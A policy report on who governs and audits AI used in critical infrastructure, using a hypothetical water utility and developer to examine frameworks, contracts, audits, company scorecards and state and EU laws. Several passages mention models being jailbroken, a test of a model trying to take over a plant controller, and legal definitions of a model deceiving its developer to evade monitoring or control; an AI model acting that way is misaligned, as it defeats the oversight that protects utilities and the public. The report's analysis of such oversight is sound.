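On 14 November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a framework intended to settle who should prevent failures, whereas contracts mostly settle who pays after them. The framework covers cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies, according to *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, describes it as voluntary, with recommendations tailored to each group.

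In Fenwick's case, the cloud provider would secure its data centres and watch for suspicious activity. The developer would test the model for dangerous abilities and support independent assessments of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure. Fenwick would maintain its own cybersecurity, be open about how it uses AI, and tell the developer how the model performs. The recommendation to report performance is a good one, because a developer is unlikely to hear about a near miss with chlorine unless somebody reports it. But it would work better if the developer also had a duty to warn other utilities, and OpenAI's standard agreement contains no such duty.

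It is unclear whether anyone still uses the framework. WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) told water companies that DHS intended it as a "living document". Within days of the framework's publication, Silva's *New Framework to Address AI Implementation in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) noted concerns that it could change. Alston & Bird explain that DHS designed it to complement the 2023 White House commitments and an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Because the framework was not binding, the new administration did not need to repeal it.

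A year later, CISA published more practical advice about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It co-wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (3 December 2025) with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's summary of the four principles, an operator should understand the particular risks of AI in a plant; consider carefully whether a proposed use is worthwhile and how to protect the data involved; set rules for governing and continually testing the system; and build in safety measures such as human oversight and a plan for responding when the AI fails.

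CISA and its partners warn of "drift", in which a model gradually stops matching the plant it describes. If Fenwick added a well with different water chemistry, for example, the assistant might keep recommending doses suited to the old supply. They also warn that the AI could bypass a safety process. Their guidance advises against letting language models make safety decisions in such plants, which is stricter than Anthropic's usage policy. A cautious utility would follow the guidance, use the assistant for advice, and leave the alarms and emergency shutoffs to simpler equipment.

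The guidance expects owners and operators to manage these risks. That makes sense for drift, because only Fenwick knows it has drilled a new well. It is less realistic for a flaw in the model, because a utility with a few engineers has little chance of finding one.

### Rules that bind particular sectors

Some sectors also have binding rules, but most of these rules apply to the operator rather than the developer. The European Union's AI Act is a partial exception. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a "safety component" in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure for danger would count, while one that only reduces Fenwick's electricity bill probably would not.

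The heaviest duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts the finished system on the market. It has to manage risks, document the system, show that it is accurate enough and design it so that people can oversee it. If Fenwick were in Europe, the provider would usually be its vendor. Fenwick itself would have to follow the instructions, assign trained staff and keep records. OpenAI or Anthropic would be a supplier and would have to agree in writing with the vendor on what information and technical help the vendor needs to comply. This could give the vendor something a standard contract does not, though the Act leaves the two companies to negotiate the details.

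These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and EU lawmakers backed that date. An assistant that Fenwick installed today could therefore run for a year before the rules applied. (The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which are already in force.)

Finance has the strongest rules on outside suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to put certain terms into their contracts for technology services. For important functions, these include service levels, rights to inspect the supplier, and a plan for leaving the supplier without disruption. An EU bank therefore couldn't accept an "as is" contract for an AI model that processes its payments, and the developer would have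 to agree to the required terms or lose the sale.

DORA also lets European regulators designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies also develop AI, but regulators oversee them because so much of finance depends on their cloud and other technology services, not because of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

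The United Kingdom has a similar regime, under which the Treasury can designate "critical third parties" to the financial system. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had still not designated anyone.

In the United States, mandatory reliability standards require the owners and operators of the main electricity grid to protect their control systems and manage the risks from their suppliers. A power company that breaks these standards can face fines of over $1 million a day, but the standards do not bind its suppliers. American water companies have no equivalent standards, but federal law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare an emergency plan. If Fenwick were in the United States, it would at least have to think about what happens when its computers fail.

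| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the provider of the finished system, with some duties for the operator | Yes, if the developer sells the finished system. Otherwise it must agree to help the provider comply |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, plus suppliers designated as critical | Through contracts. The 2025 list had Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic |
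| UK critical third-party regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Only after designation, and there had been none by January 2026 |
| US grid reliability standards | Owners and operators of the main electricity grid | Only through a power company's contract |
| US water law | Water companies serving more than 3,300 people | No |

DORA is a possible model for improving contracts without regulating the developer. A single bank might fail to persuade OpenAI to accept inspections, but when every bank in Europe has to ask for them, OpenAI has a commercial reason to agree. Water companies could benefit from the same requirement and need it more, because most are much smaller than a bank and have less to offer a developer.

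### Making failures less damaging

Pendleton and colleagues think that governments and companies should hold AI in critical infrastructure to the same standards of resilience as earlier technologies. Their recommendations are for every branch of federal and state government, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They also argue that the current boom in AI investment makes early action affordable. Acting early makes sense for Fenwick because it can insist on manual controls while it is still designing the system. Once it has removed the controls and the staff who knew how to use them have retired, restoring manual operation would be slow and expensive.

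In his separate article for HSToday, Kolasky proposes mapping, strengthening and stress-testing the systems on which AI runs, so that one failure does not spread. Fenwick could do a small version of this itself. It could ask its vendor to list every company whose failure would stop the assistant. The list might show that the main model and its backup depend on the same network provider. Fenwick could then practise running the plant without either model.

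Other groups want the government to do more. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration include strengthening basic cybersecurity and making more use of AI to defend industrial systems.

ARI (2026) argues for designating AI as critical infrastructure partly on the grounds that existing rules do not adequately manage risks across the whole sector. The patchwork of sector rules supports that claim. Designation would help companies and agencies coordinate, and might get a warning to Fenwick sooner, but it would not by itself change who pays when the assistant is wrong.

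For now, Fenwick can best protect itself through its contract with the vendor. It could require the vendor to keep the model version fixed for as long as the developer allows, to test any replacement on Fenwick's own data, and to keep a second model ready. It could also ask the vendor to accept liability well above the annual fee. A vendor might refuse these terms to one utility of Fenwick's size, but it would find it harder to refuse thirty utilities buying together.

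## Who checks the commitments, and how well have they been kept?

Fenwick Water can ask its vendor for a fixed model version and a backup, but it cannot see how the developer tested the model. It has to rely on someone who can: the developer's own staff, its board, an auditor, a government laboratory, or outside researchers who score companies.

### What each checker can see

The people who know most about a model work for the company that wants to sell it. Halden AI's safety staff can read every test log, watch the model during training and try it with its refusals removed. A university researcher sees only what Halden publishes.

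| Checker | What it can see | Who pays | Does it publish? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's safety staff | Almost everything | The company | What the company chooses | Only if management agrees |
| Board committee | What managers, staff and auditors report to it | The company | Rarely | In principle, through the board's authority over managers |
| External auditor | What its contract allows | Normally the company | Perhaps a summary | No, but it can give a bad opinion |
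| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share, often before release | Taxpayers | Some results | No, though other parts of government may be able to |
| Outside scorecards | Published documents, and answers from companies that reply to surveys | Mostly donors and universities | Yes | No |

It can be hard to tell who inside a company could stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, finds it unclear which body within Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

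Government testers don't depend on the company for income, and they may know things about real attackers that a private firm does not. Under agreements signed in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) grew out of that institute. A newer voluntary framework, which followed an executive order of 2 June 2026, lets companies give officials an advanced model to test up to 30 days before launch. Officials went through the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

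The threshold in that framework is classified, and the White House decided not to release the framework, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #79* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Secrecy has a plausible purpose, since a detailed list of tests could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. But Fenwick cannot learn from the framework which models need testing or what a good result looks like.

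CAISI has no veto, but its parent, the Commerce Department, used export controls to force Fable 5 offline in June, so a worrying test result could still lead to a halt. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the request that delayed GPT-5.6 two weeks later was meant to give the government time to assess the model. The request was not an order, but Anthropic's newest models were offline at the time, which must have made it harder to refuse.

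The UK AI Security Institute cannot block a release either. Anthropic released Fable 5 despite the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak, though the company published that finding. Disclosure like this depends on the terms of the test. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, has warned that nondisclosure agreements can limit what outside testers tell the public.

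### How an audit works

An audit is more formal than a test of what a model can do. It checks whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet some standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information", including the model's internals, training records and interviews with staff.

Suppose Halden's written standard for its water-plant test requires staff to try 20 times to get the model to take over a controller. Halden may release the model if the model succeeds no more than twice. These rules are the auditor's criteria.

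The auditor next collects evidence by reading the logs of all 20 attempts, looking for signs that anyone deleted other logs, and talking to the people who ran the attempts. The logs show one success. The auditor then repeats five of the attempts to see whether the results match. If they do, it can give an opinion, perhaps that Halden followed its standard in all important respects, and note what it did not examine.

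If the auditor finds a problem, such as three missing logs, the last stage is remediation. Halden repeats the attempts whose logs are missing, and the auditor checks the new results. The board committee should make sure this happens before the launch, because a fault repaired six weeks after launch will already have reached Halden's customers.

Brundage and colleagues add some safeguards to this process. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions. Its board should get the full report even if the public gets a shortened one. An audit should expire when its assumptions stop being true. If Halden connects its model to new tools in March, an audit opinion from January may no longer describe the product that Fenwick uses.

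They also propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor and mostly covers a particular system. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives the auditor more access and examines the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An auditor today would therefore struggle to prove that Halden had not handed over a tamer version of its model.

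The company-wide view matters for infrastructure because an agent can break out of a developer's network before there is any product to audit. The second level would include internal use, so it fits better than the first with the September accord's promise to control models during training.

### Passing a weak standard

Fenwick could learn very little from even a flawless audit of Halden. Suppose the standard gives the model ten minutes for each attempt, but the model would succeed in 14 out of 20 attempts if it had three hours, which an attacker can easily spare. The auditor's opinion would still be accurate, since Halden followed its standard, but a reader who saw only the word "passed" would conclude that the model was safe.

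Something similar happened with the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised bug bounties, or rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review published a year after the pledge, found that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied but excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked the companies, told Transformer that the wording was vague enough for such a programme to count. An auditor applying the text as written might therefore have had to accept these programmes as compliant.

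A certificate can mislead in the same way. When the Brennan Center for Justice asked companies how they had kept their promises, Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, mentioned that its cloud division had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate doesn't show whether a particular model can break into a pump controller.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and judge a company against regulations and the industry's best practice as well as its own policies. An auditor could then report both that Halden had followed its standard and that ten minutes was far too short. But best practice for testing models on industrial controllers barely exists, so two competent auditors might disagree about what would be long enough.

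If Halden chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor also has a reason to avoid an opinion that would lose it next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient firm. They also propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Several of the listed authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in demand for audits, though some of these proposals would also constrain them.

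### What auditors think of the September accord

The accord requires each of the six companies to engage an external auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord never specifies who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet the requirement with audits of very different quality.

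Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm for a narrow assessment and receives a favourable report. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the assessment excluded the major risks. If the firm had also helped design the controls, it would be judging its own work. Desai also doubts that one kind of expert is enough. Technical testers understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while traditional auditors know how to assess management, controls and evidence.

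Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also wants rules for auditors. According to the summary of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a credible market would protect firms that work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". For example, one firm might offer Halden a three-month audit for $2 million while another offers a one-week audit for $200,000. Either would satisfy the accord, and the cheaper firm is also less likely to find problems that would embarrass Halden.

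Both companies sell audits. Desai's article discloses that Schellman provides the accredited services it discusses, and A-LIGN's staff profile, *Patrick Sullivan*, links to the firm's own services, which include ISO 42001. Rules on auditors' qualifications could bring established firms more work and keep out cheaper competitors. This interest is a reason for caution about the two companies' views on who should be allowed to audit, but it doesn't weaken the observation that the accord sets no requirements, which anyone can check by reading its single page.

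Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of the auditors' work. These would make the six companies' audits easier to compare, but they would not fix a weak standard unless the auditor also had to say that it was weak. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* had already described the term "algorithmic audit" as ill-defined, and a company can exploit this by calling a quick review an audit.

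### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Audits under the accord have not yet produced a public record, but there is one for the older White House pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had joined the pledge, the last being Apple in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the pledge's wording, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats.

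A company earned a point if its own public documents, gathered by 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest before settling on a score.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points and the researchers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, so a gap of one or two points between companies means very little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to be explained by scoring disagreements.

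The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the zeros in their text but give it full marks in their tables, which would raise the average to 23% and leave 10 companies on zero.

Protecting model weights from theft is one of the most important commitments for infrastructure. A criminal who steals the weights of a model that is good at hacking escapes most of the developer's safeguards, as does anyone who downloads an open model. Testing for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and rewarding outsiders who report flaws are also directly relevant to essential services, but watermarking AI-generated images and supporting students are not.

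The overall score therefore overstates how well the industry has done on this subject. The companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related measures, partly because those without audio or image models received the points automatically. The table covers only the 12 indicators under the four commitments most relevant to infrastructure, using Wang and colleagues' scores.

| Company | All 30 indicators | The 12 on testing, information sharing, weight security and reports of flaws |
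|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 (83%) | 11 (92%) |
| Anthropic | 24 (80%) | 11 (92%) |
| Google | 23 (77%) | 7 (58%) |
| Microsoft | 22 (73%) | 8 (67%) |
| Amazon | 20 (67%) | 6 (50%) |
| Meta | 20 (67%) | 6 (50%) |
| Nvidia | 15 (50%) | 3 (25%) |
| Average of all 16 | 52% | About 37% |

OpenAI and Anthropic score higher on the narrower measure, while the other five companies score lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing non-public information with the government and for testing every type of risk named in the pledge. Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds support many operators, earned points for neither.

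### What a zero means

Amazon's score shows how the method works and where it can go wrong. Amazon earned 14 of the 18 points available for watermarking, public reporting, research on harms to society and work on large social problems. On the other 12 indicators, it earned six points, for testing its models internally, sharing information with other companies, belonging to a suitable forum, using that forum to discuss risks, describing how it secures model weights, and including AI in its bug bounty. Its total was 20 out of 30.

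Amazon missed one of the points because it didn't cover all the risks listed in the pledge. It had described several rounds of testing on subjects such as safety, security and privacy, but the researchers found no evidence that it had tested whether models could copy themselves, or what they could do when connected to other systems and tools. The second of these risks includes control of physical systems, so it is the one Fenwick would most want to know about.

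Amazon also scored zero on the use of outside testers, which looks doubtful. The researchers recorded finding no relevant evidence, but in their notes on another indicator they wrote that Amazon had reported using external testing teams. Four weeks after the study's cut-off, Schrantz wrote that Amazon had worked with other companies on ways to test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. With the point for outside testers, Amazon would have scored 70%.

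A zero therefore means the researchers found no adequate public proof. Amazon did not get the point for insider threats because the researchers saw no evidence specific to Nova, its main family of models. A company of its size probably watches for employees who might steal valuable code, and it may have good reasons not to describe how. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the 2023 pledge did not require companies to publish evidence that they had kept it.

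Some companies could have disclosed more without helping a thief, though, since at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security. Google told the Brennan Center that its models sit within its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework, but didn't say who could reach the weights or whether it had a programme to detect insider threats.

The scores can also be too generous. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others, but membership itself helped them earn points for sharing information. Joining a forum is a real step, but a company can attend meetings without learning or revealing anything useful.

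Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should be precise, fit each company's role and include a way for the public to verify them. They suggest, for example, that companies publish a report six months after making a promise. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its commitments to its actions. Outsiders can use such a page to look for gaps, even though the company writes it.

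### The record since 2024

Wang and colleagues' evidence predates Mythos, Astra and the other models that have caused the most concern about infrastructure. The newest broad scorecard is from the Future of Life Institute. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

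These grades have changed less than the companies' promises. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic 2.64 points in its July 2025 edition, where a B is worth 3, and 2.66 in 2026. Between those two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, according to Future of Life Institute. The index has changed a little since 2025, and because it averages dozens of indicators, better paperwork in other areas can also offset the loss of one important promise.

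Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. That fits the change in pause pledges but fits the rest of the record less well, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all scored higher than a year earlier. Of the five American and British-based developers graded in both years, only xAI's score fell sharply, from 1.23 to 0.65. For the first time, xAI also did not return the institute's survey.

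The index's section on risk assessment is the most useful part for infrastructure. It covers whether companies test for dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks, give outsiders meaningful access before release, and let independent experts review the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in this section, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four companies failed. Other sections include relevant indicators on monitoring internal use and reporting serious incidents.

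The institute acknowledges that it has to assume company reports are truthful. Companies disclose so little about how they protect their model weights that the institute doesn't assess it, so the index can't show whether the worst result in the 2025 study has improved. The experts also decide how much each indicator counts, and the institute doesn't publish the grades each expert gives.

Some indicators reward agreement with the institute more than safe conduct. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject the ban and still test carefully whether its models could be used to attack a power grid.

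Direct tests avoid some of these problems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against its attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that it broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

### Late and missing documents

It is easier to prove that a company has not published a safety policy than that it has tested a model poorly. The 16 original Seoul signatories had until February 2025 to publish a frontier safety policy. In December 2025, METR counted only 12 companies that had done so. If its count is complete, at least four signatories still had no published policy ten months after the deadline.

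One was probably Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company still had no published framework in 2026. The institute also urges Mistral, another original signatory, to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks either, but they were not among the original 16 signatories, so they did not break a promise made in Seoul. A utility choosing a model might reasonably care more about whether the developer has a framework than about whether it promised one.

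Late reports are harder to judge because the 2023 pledge required a public report on each significant new model but set no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later, a long delay if a customer had already connected the model to its equipment. Google had called the first release experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Each company decided for itself what counted as "experimental" or "frontier".

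A report published promptly can still rest on rushed work, which a record of publication dates would not show. Transformer's review cites a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

Companies can also change a policy after publishing it. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to frontier developers' safety frameworks. Such changes matter to an auditor, who needs to know which version of a policy applied on the day of a release, and to Fenwick, if its contract refers to the developer's policy without attaching a dated copy.

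The available records are more useful for judging whether a developer takes hacking seriously than for choosing a model to run a plant. None of the index's 37 indicators covers outages, notice before a model's retirement, or errors in industrial work. OpenAI could earn an A for risk assessment and still supply a model that misreads Fenwick's chlorine sensor. To check for such errors, the utility needs test results from its own equipment, and it will have to pay for most of the testing.

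## Which promises has the law made binding?

Until recently, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than a low score from outside evaluators. Four laws now require the largest developers to manage severe risks and answer to a regulator or attorney general: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. The American laws mostly require companies to keep promises they chose themselves. The European law requires more, but it also lets companies decide many of the details.

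SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two state laws take effect at the start of 2027 ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe it as part of an emerging patchwork of state rules (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

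### Which developers the laws cover

The three state laws use the same tests to determine which developers they cover. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue, including that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large ones. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

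The AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

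The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no express geographical limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. A frontier model available to customers online across the United States and Europe will usually fall under all four laws.

### What developers must publish

Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a frontier safety policy with required contents. The text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA lists ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of using a model internally. New York and Illinois have nearly the same list. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck,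 2026) notes that New York's amendments brought its law closer to California's.

A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The 2023 White House pledge set no such deadline. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

"Deploy" here means making a model available to any third party for use, so Halden AI couldn't avoid the report by supplying its model to only a few banks. But the definition excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company might try to rely on that exception by describing a public launch as "experimental".

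Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These give the state some information about the period before launch, which Halden's original promise did not cover. Fenwick Water would not see the summaries, because they are confidential.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register by filing a statement that names their main owners and contacts, and to help pay to administer the law. A developer risks a fine of $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further reporting rules, so New York's requirements could become stricter without another vote.

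In Europe, developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show that they do by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

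Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, with almost no redactions. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office should therefore see much more than a utility does.

### Following a policy and meeting a standard

A large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The state chooses the subjects that the framework must address, but the developer sets its own limits. Suppose Halden's framework includes its limit of two successes in 20 attempts to take over a water-plant controller. If the model succeeds three times and Halden releases it anyway, the state attorney general can seek a penalty even if nobody attacks a water plant. If the framework had allowed 15 successes, the same release would have complied with it.

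The bill New York's legislature originally passed, in June 2025, went further. It would have barred developers from deploying models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. A court could then have judged that 15 successes were too many, regardless of what Halden's framework allowed. Willkie (2025) gives the bill's maximum fines as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

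Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025, but only after agreeing with legislators to amend it substantially, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It repeals the older text, including the ban on unreasonable risk. It also replaces two of the older text's central terms, "critical harm" and "safety incident", with California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

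A general safety standard has real drawbacks, because Halden could not know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable, and judges would have to choose between tests that experts disagree about. But a law that enforces only a company's own policy gives the least protection against the companies with the laxest policies, and it gives every company a reason to promise less.

The European code falls between these approaches. Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable", a term each company defines for itself. The company must set measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests, and justify its choices to the AI Office. It must also test against four listed dangers, one of which is large-scale cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The code doesn't set a maximum number of successes, but Halden would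 find it hard to justify 15 out of 20 to a competent regulator.

### What a company can still change

The state laws require a large developer to follow its framework but let it amend the framework at any time without approval. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so customers may learn about the change only after it has taken effect. Halden could raise its limit from two successes to five this way.

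Halden couldn't release the model first and then amend the rule to excuse itself, because the release would already have broken the framework in force that day. It also couldn't drop one of the ten compulsory subjects or keep a material change secret. If Anthropic's old promise to pause training had been in a framework that SB 53 covers, the law would not have stopped the company from removing the promise, but would have required it to publish its reasons.

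It can be hard to decide which of a developer's documents counts as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, but it also has a separate, better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so someone could argue that both qualify. Anthropic could reply that it has clearly designated the Frontier Compliance Framework. A customer who wants to rely on a promise should check whether it appears in the designated document.

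Joint pledges can also become binding this way. None of the four laws refers to the September 2026 accord, but if a company copies the accord's promise of an external auditor into its framework, that promise is enforceable until the company amends the framework.

The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, wherever the company makes them. Halden could face a penalty if it announced that an outside laboratory had tested its model for attacks on water supplies when none had. An incorrect statement is exempt if Halden made it reasonably and in good faith. The ban would probably not cover an exaggerated claim about chlorine advice unless the claim concerned catastrophic harm.

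Amending a framework is somewhat harder under the European code. A company has to record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The company must also keep the framework "state-of-the-art", review it at least once a year, and list any times it failed to follow the framework. The AI Office could therefore challenge a change that weakened the framework, whereas a Californian official could mostly only check that Halden had published the change.

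### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's legislators removed a similar requirement, due to begin in 2030, from SB 53.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to do so on site and without taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

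These rules address many of the auditors' complaints about the September accord. The Act does not expressly bar a firm from auditing controls it helped design, but the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest, and general auditing standards may prohibit such audits anyway.

The audit covers compliance with the Act, including the duty to follow the framework. But the Act does not require the auditor to criticise a weak framework, such as one with Halden's ten-minute limit on each attempt. Because the penalty for a first violation cannot exceed $1 million, skipping the first audit might also cost less than paying for a thorough one.

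### Which incidents developers must report

The state laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, and the definition has two parts. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Second, the incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

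- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It does not mention critical infrastructure, and it covers cyberattacks only when they occur without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed Halden's model step by step while it shut down a power grid, the attack might not qualify.

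Companies have to report a "critical safety incident", which can happen in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

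California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, developers must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

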